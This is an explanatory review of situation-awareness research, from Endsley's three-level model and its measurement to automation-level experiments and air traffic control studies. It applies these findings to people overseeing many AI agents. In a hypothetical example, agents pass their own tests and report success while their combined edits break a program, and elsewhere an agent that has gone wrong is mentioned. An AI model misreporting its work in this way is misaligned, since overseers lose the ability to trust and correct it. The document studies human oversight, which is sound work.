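# Situational awareness for people overseeing many AI agents at once

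## Situation awareness and the task of watching many AI agents

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means for their task and what is likely to happen next. The term began with fighter pilots, who needed a name for the difficulty of keeping track of an air battle while fighting in it, as the psychologist John Flach recounts in Garland and Endsley's 1995 proceedings, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted it in the late 1980s and applied it to air traffic control, nuclear power, anaesthesia and military command. It now also applies to overseeing AI agents. One person may run several agents at once, a company may run thousands, and somebody has to be responsible for what they do.

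### What an overseer does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the agent from the model inside it. The model interprets, reasons and picks the next action. The agent is the model plus its scaffolding, which consists of a memory, a set of tools and a loop that calls the model again after each result. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the better it can work toward an assigned goal without step-by-step instructions, act without a person in between and adapt to unforeseen situations. An overseer of such a system has to check a trajectory, often a long one, rather than a single answer. The agent's trace is the record of that trajectory, with every message, tool call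 and result in order.

An overseer is a person who watches agents and can correct, redirect or stop them. A fleet is all the agents that an overseer or team is responsible for at a given time. Overseers assign work, watch its progress, answer agents' questions, intervene when something is going wrong, and accept or reject the results. An escalation occurs when an agent or an automatic monitor passes a decision or a warning to a person.

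Long before AI agents existed, human factors researchers called this kind of work supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals for automated systems, watches them and intervenes, but does not do the task by hand. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk in London, Mica Endsley placed supervisory control at level nine on a ten-level scale of automation, just below full automation. The levels differ in who monitors, generates options, selects one and implements it. At level nine, the computer generates, selects and implements, and the human and computer share the monitoring.

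A person overseeing six agents will seldom work at one level, though. If agent 3 proposes three designs and waits for a choice, that piece of work drops to level seven, where the human selects, while the other five agents continue at level nine. The overseer then has to make a considered decision about agent 3's designs while lightly monitoring the other agents.

Some of that watching may come too late to prevent errors. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report on military teams of people and AI systems, uses the phrase "on the loop" for operations that are too fast or too high in volume for a person to be expected to step in before an error occurs. The person can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. Richard and colleagues expect agents to push supervision toward this arrangement, because opaque and changing behaviour makes agents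 harder for the operator to understand, and delegation from agent to agent shortens the time between a failure and its effects. Their argument is a good one, but it rests on a review of 240 testing practices that did not cover experiments on human operators, so it is still an expectation.

### The three levels

Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 and published her full model, which has three levels, in 1995. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements in one's surroundings and the state of each. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean, given the person's goals. Level 3 is projection of their status into the near future. Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, distinct from the process of acquiring that knowledge and from the decision that follows.

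In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an overseer has six agents working on one program. Agent 2 is renaming a function in the file that handles payments. Agent 5, assigned to add refunds, has just planned an edit to the same file that will call the function by its old name. Each agent works in its own copy of the program, so neither has the other's changes.

At level 1, the overseer sees the payments file in both plans, on separate screens and perhaps several minutes apart. At level 2, the overseer understands that the edits are incompatible. Seeing the overlap is not enough to know this, because the screens would show the same overlap if both agents were only correcting the spelling of comments in different parts of the file, which would be harmless. At level 3, the overseer foresees that both agents will pass their own tests and report success, but refunds will fail once someone combines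 the two copies. An overseer who foresees this can hold agent 5 back for ten minutes, which is a trivial delay. An overseer who discovers the problem an hour later has to find out which of two accepted results broke the program.

A competent person might miss it because attention and working memory are limited. Endsley identifies these as the main limits in her chapter of Garland and Endsley's proceedings. Attention alternates between being directed by goals and being directed by striking events. An overseer busy with agent 3's question reads the other traces, if at all, for what bears on agent 3. A red banner will pull the overseer away from that question, but a filename in the fourth line of a plan will not. Working memory then has to hold whatever the overseer notices. Six agents make 15 pairs that might collide, and twenty make 190, so holding every agent's files in mind and comparing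 them soon becomes impractical.

Experienced people cope by using mental models, their stored understanding of how a system works. A mental model directs their attention to where trouble usually starts, and lets them recognise familiar types of situation and project what will happen next. An overseer who has seen a renaming go wrong before may need only a glimpse to recognise the problem. But mental models also create expectations, and people tend to see what they expect. An overseer who divided up the work that morning so that the tasks would not overlap is less likely to notice when they do.

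A person's mental model of an AI agent can also go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that retains memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Endsley's talk lists remarks by pilots who do not understand their automation, starting with "What is it doing now?" (a level 1 question) and "Why is it doing that?" (level 2). Both questions are harder to answer for people who have only been watching. When automation fails, these people take over more slowly or less well, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

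Awareness also differs from effort. In a 1995 chapter, Endsley argued that the two can vary independently over a wide range. A bored overseer may put in little effort and know little about what is happening, while a good display may give an overseer a full picture with hardly any effort. Awareness is necessarily at risk only when demands exceed a person's capacity. Her later data seem to fit this view less well. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose for people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task.

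### Several people, one fleet

If two people split the fleet, Ana might oversee agents 1 to 3 and Ben agents 4 to 6. Individual situation awareness is what each of them knows. Team situation awareness, in a definition the National Academies committee takes from Endsley, is the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things they all need to know.

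Ben does not need to know about agent 1's progress, and displaying it to him would only add to his load. But he and Ana both need to know which agents are changing the payments file. If Ana has spotted both edits and Ben has not, team awareness is deficient even though Ana knows, because Ben is the one who can hold agent 5 back.

The committee expects the most trouble in teams that form quickly for a short task. Their members sit in different places, join at different times or work different shifts, and have not worked together long enough to know what their colleagues know. Many software teams would fit that description. The committee proposes tailoring each person's display to their role. Each person could also turn on or off a view of what matters to their teammates. This is more selective than a shared operational picture, which gives everyone responsible for a situation the same view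 of it.

The committee also applies the scheme to the AI systems themselves. An AI teammate may need an up-to-date model of the task, of the people it works with and of its own limits. The last of these is called AI self-awareness, a term the committee says does not imply consciousness. If agent 5 had kept a record of agent 2's plan, it could have escalated the conflict to Ben without either overseer having to notice it first. The committee considers the value of such models an open research question, and warns that people and AI systems take in different data and interpret it differently, so mismatches are likely.

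### How researchers measure it

Endsley's own method is a freeze probe called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter runs the task in a simulator, stops it at moments the participant cannot predict, hides the displays and asks what is going on. The overseer with six agents might be asked which agents plan to edit the payments file, whether any two agents' changes conflict, and which agent will run into trouble first. The experimenter scores the answers for each level of awareness against what was true at that moment. Writing good questions takes a detailed analysis of the job, and the questions have to cover a wide range, or participants will start to prepare for the test.

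SAGAT has more evidence behind it than any rival. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found that in 85.5% of 152 studies it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted between two conditions. The figure was 94% for the 64 studies that used the method as intended. It seems fair to discount these results somewhat, since Endsley invented SAGAT. There is also little evidence on its reliability. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of the questions' internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

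Reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb the work. Endsley found 11 studies that tested this, and none showed harm to performance. Other reviewers call the method intrusive and poorly suited to real operations. Software agents should be easier to freeze than aircraft, but the systems they act on would keep running.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions while the participant keeps working with the displays visible. The participant accepts each question when ready, and the experimenter records the answer and how long it took. The method is based on the idea that knowing exactly where to look is a useful kind of awareness, even if the person doesn't remember the detail. That seems to suit an overseer, who can always open a trace. But participants can put off a question until things are quiet, so the method tends to measure their awareness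 at better moments, and answering adds work. By Endsley's count, SPAM detected 64% of the expected differences, and it worsened performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies.

Self-ratings are the cheapest method and the least trustworthy. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which R. M. Taylor introduced in 1990, participants rate three things after the task: the demand that the situation made on their attention (D), the attention they had to supply (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is

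U − (D − S).

Suppose an overseer rates understanding at 4 out of 7, demand at 6 and supply at 4, for a score of 2. A new dashboard then tidies the screen, and the overseer rates demand at 3, leaving the other ratings unchanged. The score rises to 5, although the overseer knows no more about the payments file than before.

The understanding rating is also flawed because people cannot mark themselves down for things they do not know they missed. In practice, self-ratings follow confidence and outcomes. People who did well at the task tend to rate their awareness higher afterwards, whatever they knew at the time. Most studies that compare SART with probes find no significant correlation between them. A fluent summary at the top of a dashboard could therefore easily raise self-ratings while awareness stayed the same, or even fell because people had stopped reading the traces.

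Performance measures track results instead, such as how many conflicts the overseer prevented or how quickly. Results are what people ultimately care about, but they measure awareness only indirectly. Endsley describes the link as probabilistic. A disoriented pilot at high altitude will often avoid an accident, and an overseer who never noticed the two edits may likewise be lucky if agent 5 happens to abandon its task. People with adequate awareness can also make poor decisions. Endsley reports a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of cases involved poor decisions by crews who appeared to have adequate awareness.

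### Whether the concept explains anything

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a real thing that can be measured. In Garland and Endsley's proceedings, Flach objects that the reasoning can be circular. An investigator sees that a pilot failed to respond to a threat, describes this as a loss of situation awareness, and then treats that loss as the cause of the failure. Flach compares situation awareness to caloric, a substance that physicists once thought flowed between hot and cold bodies and explained their temperatures. In the same volume, Charles Billings calls situation awareness an abstraction that nobody can measure and nobody should use to explain an error, although he allows that one can measure what an operator knows about particular features of a situation.

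The objection applies to figures like the one in Endsley's talk, which lists situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88% of the major-airline accidents associated with human error between 1989 and 1992. Reviewers who produce such a figure already know that the aircraft crashed, and it is hard to see how they could stop that knowledge from affecting their judgement of what the crew had understood.

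Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, broadened the criticism. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of people to relax when automation works well, but their argument covers similar concepts, which they call folk models. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that these models cannot be proven false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather have the field study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

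Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can define all three through behavioural, physiological and subjective measures, and that all three are falsifiable and distinct from performance.

The reply seems right on the narrow point, at least where someone has used a probe. An experimenter can freeze the simulation before the two edits are combined, score the overseer's answers, and only then resume it to see whether the program breaks. The awareness score is then independent of the outcome and may fail to predict it. An accident report that works backwards from the damage has no such independent measure.

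It is less clear how well awareness predicts performance. The National Academies committee cites Endsley's count of 47 studies in which it did, but Endsley counted only positive and statistically significant results, so the count cannot show how often awareness failed to predict performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, ran a separate meta-analysis because of concerns that the concept may not capture the psychological processes behind performance. A more recent meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

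Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, instead attribute awareness to the whole system of people and tools. Each person and device holds part of the information, from its own angle, and the parts have to be compatible but not identical. People and devices pass information to each other in what the paper calls transactions. Its example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected because the cockpit systems had lost the airspeed, and the crew did not know why it had disconnected. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a 2015 reply to Dekker from the same school of thought, accepts that the concept would deserve his criticism if it were only a way of finding the faulty human part, but argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. Endsley rejected this use of the word that year,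 answering that a display or a report holds data but inanimate objects are not aware of anything.

The disagreement matters in practice for the six agents. Someone using Endsley's account would check whether the overseer knew about the two edits, while someone using Stanton's would check whether the two plans were ever brought together anywhere and whether the result reached a person or program that could act on it. A simple lock on the payments file would prevent the collision without anyone being aware of it, and whether we call the lock "aware" matters little. Stanton and colleagues recommend an individual model for stable tasks with an accepted right way of doing them, and a system model when the picture of the situation is spread over many parts and keeps changing. A fleet of agents is clearly closer to the second case. But particular people are still responsible for what happens, so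 it seems best to keep "situation awareness" for what people know and to trace separately where the information was.

### Four questions for each case

Pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators, commanders and the overseers of AI agents do very different work, and four questions make their cases comparable:

- What did the overseers have to know?
- What did their displays and reports show them?
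- What did they miss, and at which of the three levels?
- How did anyone measure it?

The first two questions distinguish a fault in the display from a lapse by the person. If no screen ever showed the two plans side by side, the overseer's failure to connect them is mostly a display fault. The fourth question is included because of Flach's circle. In a simulator, there may be probe scores to use as evidence. After a real incident, there is usually only the record of what happened and when people reacted. That record can show how late they were, but not whether they failed to see the problem, failed to understand it, or understood it and decided badly.

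## The 1995 navigation experiment: losing track when automation decides

By the early 1990s researchers had several explanations for the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in taking over from automation they have only been watching. Their attention might wander, they might trust the automation too much to check it, or their skills might have faded. They might also be looking at the right things but not understand them, because they had left the thinking to the automation. These explanations call for different remedies. An alarm will help someone whose attention has wandered but do little for someone already looking at the screen. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment that could partly distinguish between the explanations.

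### Choosing a route with an expert system

Students did a car navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, either helped them choose or chose for them. Endsley and Kiris had already simulated such a system in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (1993). In one scenario from that earlier study, which illustrates this kind of task, a driver is running late and can afford only four gallons of fuel. The freeway would take 2 hours 10 minutes and 4.2 gallons, a two-lane highway 2 hours 30 minutes and 3.2 gallons, and a one-lane road 3 hours 5 minutes and 3 gallons. The system gives each route a probability of being the best choice, with 63% for the two-lane highway.

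A driver who works through this unaided finds that the freeway is fastest but exceeds the fuel limit by a fifth of a gallon, and so will know what to do if fuel turns out to be slightly cheaper. A driver who just accepts the 63% may have read the same numbers without noticing how they relate.

In the 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision the participants kept:

| Level of control | Who decides | Who carries it out |
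|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without advice | The person |
| Decision support | The person, with the system's advice | The person |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees | The system |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoes | The system |
| Full automation | The system | The system |

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide by themselves. The system had obviously stopped, so nobody had to detect the failure. Endsley and Kiris timed the decisions that followed. They also asked the participants about the situation, and scored perception (level 1) separately from comprehension (level 2).

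People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the automation failed than people who had worked manually, and they had lower situational awareness. Both effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still had some influence over the decisions.

The loss of awareness was in comprehension. Participants who had been watching could report the facts about as well as anyone else, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris therefore called a shift from active to passive processing the most likely cause. Inattentive or complacent people should have missed the facts as well, and skills would hardly have faded within one short experiment. Their claim seems about as strong as the design allows, since they inferred the passivity from the pattern of answers rather than observing it.

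### Which part of the work to keep

If having a say protects people, it matters which part of the work they have a say in. Endsley and Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using the ten-level scale on which supervisory control is level nine. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) seems to describe the same experiment.

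Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes drift toward the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed over full manual control at three random moments, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters stopped the simulation three times for freeze probes.

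Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the choices and the computer only helped carry them out. Planning jointly with the computer was worse than leaving the planning entirely to either the person or the computer, according to Endsley and Kaber. Recovery, however, was slower after two modes that let people line up targets in advance. In batch processing (level three), the person chooses and the computer works through the queue. In automated decision making (level eight), the computer chooses. Kaber and Endsley think that people with a queue were attending to future targets and had lost track of the system's present state.

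As in 1995, the awareness scores differed significantly only in comprehension, but this time in the opposite direction. Students understood the priorities and progress of the task better when the computer made the selection or shared in it, including under full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, since students who had to plan, monitor and select had less time to take in the boxes. That is plausible because the boxes never stop moving. People who hand over a decision can lose the understanding that comes from making it, but they can also gain the time they need to understand everything else. Which effect is larger probably depends on how busy they are.

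In the 1999 experiment, automated decision making produced good comprehension but poor recovery. This suggests that a person can understand a task well and still be slow to take back control of it. In the 1995 experiment, low awareness and slow decisions had occurred together, so it was natural to infer that low awareness caused the slow decisions.

### Eighteen experiments and a metaphor

Single experiments of this size cannot settle much. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. In each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and asked whether results rose or fell along that ranking. Their measure was Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

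τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. If an experiment compares three degrees of automation and recovery gets worse at each step, all three pairs count against automation and τ is −1.

More automation helped routine work (average τ of 0.51 over 16 experiments) but hurt performance after a failure (−0.34 over nine). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.) The average for situation awareness was −0.29, though only five experiments found a loss. Four found no effect, and two found a gain, one of them the experiment with the drifting boxes. The 1995 navigation experiment found one of the clearest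 losses, at −0.84 for both awareness and recovery.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. This loses information about how large the effects were.

Its most useful suggestion is that the harm begins when automation goes from gathering or analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The proposed explanation, which resembles Endsley and Kiris's, is that people remember and understand a choice better if they generate it themselves. By this account, an agent that explains what is wrong with a program would leave its overseer in a much better position than an agent that also picks the repair. The evidence is thin, though, because only two of the six experiments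 seem to have measured recovery, judging by the values for individual experiments.

The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the hope, raised by the 1995 experiment, that a middle level of automation gives most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Each increase in automation appeared to improve routine work and to make automation failures riskier.

### The control-room challenge

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students, and only three of the studies used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the prediction on expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more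 automation did no worse, and they scored better on the study's measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the valve failed in the simulator while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people who lose the automation they have been relying on, or whose automation gives them bad advice. Better help with managing faults might well improve how people manage them, and that would not contradict the effect.

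They also objected to the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew how important different plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference.

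These are good objections, and the one about the valve seems decisive against the strongest version of the claim. The objection that the operators' self-ratings should carry more weight is weaker. Those ratings suggested that more automation put the operators further out of the loop, as Wickens and colleagues pointed out, but self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. Four of the people who wrote the reply had also worked on the lumberjack effect or the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result.

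In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had made a broader argument that the reply does not refute. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave too unpredictably for anyone to deduce how people will perform from trends in laboratory tasks. They would prefer to derive principles from studies of the complex settings themselves. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis had little data from such settings, and they consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms. The effect seems well supported for simple tasks but unproven for expert work.

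The dispute helps distinguish two situations that can look alike on the screen of someone overseeing agents. In one, the program has a fault and the agent is helping to find it, so more automation may simply be good. In the other, the agent itself has gone wrong, and the overseer has been relying on it to report what is happening.

### Bainbridge's ironies, forty years on

Bainbridge (1983) had argued much of this before the experiments in *Ironies of Automation*, using the example of industrial plants that run by themselves until something abnormal happens. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest part of the job.

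Operators need time to learn the current state of a process before they take it over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in quickly after a failure doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. The plant is also likely to be behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. The early automated plants relied on monitoring staff who had once controlled the process by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that their successors would have the same knowledge.

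Bainbridge finds it ironic that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it decides correctly. The operator cannot redo the computer's reasoning in real time, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggests that if a person must check the details, the computer should use methods and work at a pace the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

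In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that these problems remain and that AI adds to them. She calls the general problem the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over when it fails.

She then lists five ironies specific to AI. Her claim that AI is still not very intelligent was based on the systems of early 2023 and is now outdated. The other four depend on AI being capable, so progress makes them more pressing. People find it hard to form a mental model of a system that learned its behaviour from data, because it has no explicit rules to study and its behaviour may change. They are also poor at noticing when their own awareness is low and they need to pay more attention. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% thought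 the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Hidden biases in a system's advice are hard to correct for, because people tend to start from the advice when they look for evidence. The more natural a system's language, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it.

The two papers differ most on what a person could inspect. Bainbridge's operator faced a computer that followed written rules, and the obstacle was mainly speed. Endsley's user faces a system that even its developers may not understand. An AI agent falls somewhere between them. Nobody can read its rules, but it writes out a plan in ordinary language, and its trace records what it did. The overseer therefore has much more to go on than a bare recommendation, but can easily read a fluent plan, find nothing wrong with it, and come away believing they understand the problem. Endsley's paper reviews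 older forms of automation and early AI, so applying it to agents requires judgement, but the concern seems well founded.

### Approving a plan and waiting

An overseer who approves an agent's plan and then waits is working at close to the consensual level of the 1995 experiment, since the agent proposes, the person agrees and the agent acts. On that evidence, overseers should understand the work better than they would under full automation, but less well than if they had planned it themselves. This advantage may not last, because the students judged one small decision at a time, while an agent makes many further choices after its plan is approved, so most of the wait is closer to full automation.

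The pattern of the loss probably carries over too. An hour after approving agent 5's plan to add refunds, an overseer may well remember which files the plan named but be unable to say why the agent chose that approach or which other change would break it. A test of recall would not reveal the problem. Noting what they expect a plan to contain before opening it might help overseers, because they would generate at least part of the answer themselves. This follows from the passive-processing explanation, but none of these experiments tried it.

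Batch processing may resemble overseeing six agents even more closely. An overseer who approves six plans in a row has set up a queue, and is likely to be thinking about the next plan when an earlier one goes wrong.

The experiment also differs in other ways from overseeing many agents. The students had one task and one expert system, so they did not have to remember which of several systems had done what, and they had nothing else to do while it worked. A busy overseer might do worse for that reason, or might do better, like the students who understood the drifting boxes more fully once the computer made some of the choices.

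The largest difference from overseeing agents is that people in the 1995 experiment knew when the automation had failed. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they then took to decide. They did not measure how long people would take to notice that a system which still appeared to be working had begun to choose badly. In aviation, that delay in noticing has sometimes been the dangerous part. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the trouble until the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet. They also describe a 1987 crash in Detroit that killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps for take-off, and the warning system they relied on did not alert them. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent's failure is not obvious when it passes its own tests and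 reports success while breaking something else.

Unlike the pilot, the overseer can often stop the work before taking over. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap, and leaving people to stabilise only those processes that cannot safely stop. Much of what agents do on a private copy of a program can be stopped easily. The overseer can halt the agent and spend half an hour studying the trace, much as the plant operators studied their process before a shift, and the delay does little harm. It can do more harm once the agent has sent a payment, deleted a database or changed a system that other people are using.

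## Air traffic control: how controllers keep track of many aircraft

Unlike the students whose expert system stopped, air traffic controllers seldom get a clear sign that something is wrong. Two aircraft can be on converging paths even though both are following their instructions and look normal on the screen. The danger comes from the combination, as it did with the two edits to the payments file. Controllers prevent nearly all such conflicts while looking after perhaps a dozen aircraft, so their methods are worth studying for ideas about overseeing agents. In the 1990s, planners proposed letting pilots keep their own aircraft apart, so researchers have also studied what happens when controllers only watch.

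### Working a sector

Most of this research concerns en route control, which covers aircraft between airports. A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with fixed sides and often a floor and a ceiling. One controller or a small team is responsible for the aircraft in a sector and speaks to their pilots on one radio frequency. Controllers qualify for particular sectors and have to learn each one's routes, usual trouble spots and agreements with neighbouring sectors.

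Controllers' main duty is to keep aircraft separated. At American centres in the 1990s, aircraft below 29,000 feet had to stay at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the vertical minimum doubled above that height. A controller who lets two aircraft come closer commits an operational error, though the limits leave a wide margin before a collision. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, recorded 430 operational errors at en route centres in 1993. The centres handled 37 million aircraft that year, or about one error for every 86,000 aircraft.

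The radar screen shows each aircraft as a symbol with a data block giving its call sign, altitude and speed. The controller also has a flight strip for each flight, with its route, requested altitude and expected times at points along the way. Strips were originally slips of paper in plastic holders. Controllers wrote their instructions on them, kept them in order, and pushed one out of line as a reminder that the flight needed attention. Many centres now use electronic strips or a list on a screen. The controller has to keep comparing the plan on the strips or list with what the radar shows.

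Controllers call their understanding of the traffic "the picture". It covers where each aircraft is, where it will be in several minutes, which pairs need watching and what the controller intends to do about them. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes a loop in which what controllers perceive builds their awareness, which then guides what they look at next. This means a gap in the picture can last, since the controller has no particular reason to look there.

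The work usually starts with an event, such as a new arrival, a pilot's request to climb or a change in the weather. Thirteen aircraft make 78 pairs, but a controller can dismiss most of them at a glance because the aircraft are at different altitudes or flying apart. For the few that remain, the controller projects both paths, chooses a change of altitude, heading or speed, and radios it to a pilot as a clearance. The pilot reads the clearance back while the controller listens for mistakes. The controller then has to check that the aircraft does what the pilot said it would.

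When an aircraft nears the edge of the sector, the controller offers it to the next sector electronically, and its data block flashes on the receiving controller's screen. The receiving controller looks at it and accepts it. The first controller tells the pilot to change frequency only after this acceptance and after resolving any conflict with other aircraft in the first sector. This procedure, called a handoff, leaves no moment when each controller can assume the other is responsible.

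Controllers also relieve each other during a shift, while the traffic keeps moving. Under American procedures, the incoming controller first watches the screen and listens to the radio. The two then work through a checklist of weather, equipment faults, airspace restrictions and traffic, including clearances that pilots have not yet completed. The incoming controller says aloud that they are taking over, and the outgoing one stays briefly to check that nothing was missed.

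In an FAA analysis that Endsley and Rodgers cite, misuse of information already on the radar display contributed to 47% of operational errors, coordination problems to 15%, and poor relief briefings to 3%. The figure for briefings is hard to interpret without knowing how much working time falls just after one.

### What controllers remembered of a replay

Investigators used to reconstruct operational errors largely from interviews and written records. In the early 1990s the FAA built SATORI, a system that replays the radar picture in sync with the radio calls. Endsley and Rodgers used it to show real errors to 20 experienced controllers at the Atlanta centre, all qualified for the area where the errors had happened.

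Each replay covered the ten minutes before an error. Endsley and Rodgers stopped it and blanked the screen twice, two minutes before the error and at the moment of the error. The controllers knew the replay would stop, but not when. At each stop they received a sector map with no aircraft on it, marked every aircraft they knew about, and answered questions about each one. This was a freeze probe applied to a recording, so they had not controlled the traffic themselves.

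On average there were about 13 aircraft, and the controllers marked 67% of them. The middle column of the table shows how often they were right about the aircraft they marked. The last column, which Endsley and Rodgers use for comparison, comes from a 1991 study by Mogford and Tansley of trainees controlling simulated traffic.

| Detail of the aircraft | Controllers watching replays | Trainees controlling traffic |
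|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 60% | 73% |
| Heading | 48% | 82% |
| Call sign | 38% (flight number only) | 55% |
| Speed | 28% | 53% |

Because the controllers had left out a third of the aircraft, they knew the altitude of only about 40% of those present. They did worst with aircraft that had received a clearance but not yet completed it, identifying 23% of them.

When controllers had more than roughly eight to ten aircraft, the share they could report fell quickly, and above about ten they also knew less about the aircraft they did report. The number of aircraft accounted for a third of the variation in the share reported. It had no detectable effect on how well controllers identified pairs that had lost separation or were about to, which they did 86% of the time. Endsley and Rodgers conclude that busy controllers give up detail to keep track of what matters most, and consider this a sensible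 strategy that occasionally causes an error.

The 86% is less reassuring than it looks, because the controllers mostly recognised a conflict once it had happened and seldom foresaw it. For each of the 14 errors, Endsley and Rodgers also list what share of the controllers watching it named the two aircraft involved as a conflict. The average was about 84% at the moment of the error but only 11% two minutes earlier. Some of these conflicts may not have existed at that earlier point, since the original controller's mistaken clearance could have come later. But in several cases the cause was a difference in climb or descent rates, which an observer could perhaps have projected. Endsley and Rodgers also did not count false warnings, so listing many doubtful pairs would not have lowered a controller's score.

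In 12 cases there is a record of whether the controller who made the error knew about it, and in eight of them the controller did not. Distraction by other aircraft was the most common cause of the errors. Errors could also happen in light traffic, as when a controller with only two aircraft in the sector misjudged how their rates of climb would bring them together.

### Controlling and watching

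The trainees' better scores suggest that controlling traffic helps people remember it. The comparison is loose, because the two studies had different traffic and participants. Two later experiments directly compared controlling with watching.

Both were responses to Free Flight, a plan to let pilots choose their own routes and, in its most ambitious form, keep their own aircraft a safe distance from others. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published one of the experiments in 2001. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of their paper, describes how certified controllers worked the same simulated traffic in two ways. As active controllers, they detected potential conflicts and issued clearances to resolve them, while as monitors they only clicked a button when they detected one. Traffic averaged 11 aircraft in the moderate condition and 17 in the heavy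 one.

The controllers missed 15% of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. Whether they were controlling or only monitoring traffic did not significantly affect these rates, but active controllers detected conflicts earlier, an average of 251 seconds in advance compared with 197 seconds for monitors. All of this difference came from heavy traffic, where monitors detected conflicts nearly two minutes later.

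Losing two minutes is serious when controllers have about four minutes of warning in total. But there are two reasons for caution. A missed conflict has no detection time, so the figures for heavy traffic are probably based on about a third of the conflicts. The controllers were also unused to aircraft that did not follow fixed routes, and might have improved with practice.

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, had found a similar pattern with a different measure. They used SPAM, in which controllers answer questions with their displays still visible, and took slower answers as a sign of lower awareness. Heavier traffic did not slow the controllers' answers when they were in charge, but it slowed them sharply when they were only monitoring. Afterwards, the controllers rated their awareness as equally good in both roles.

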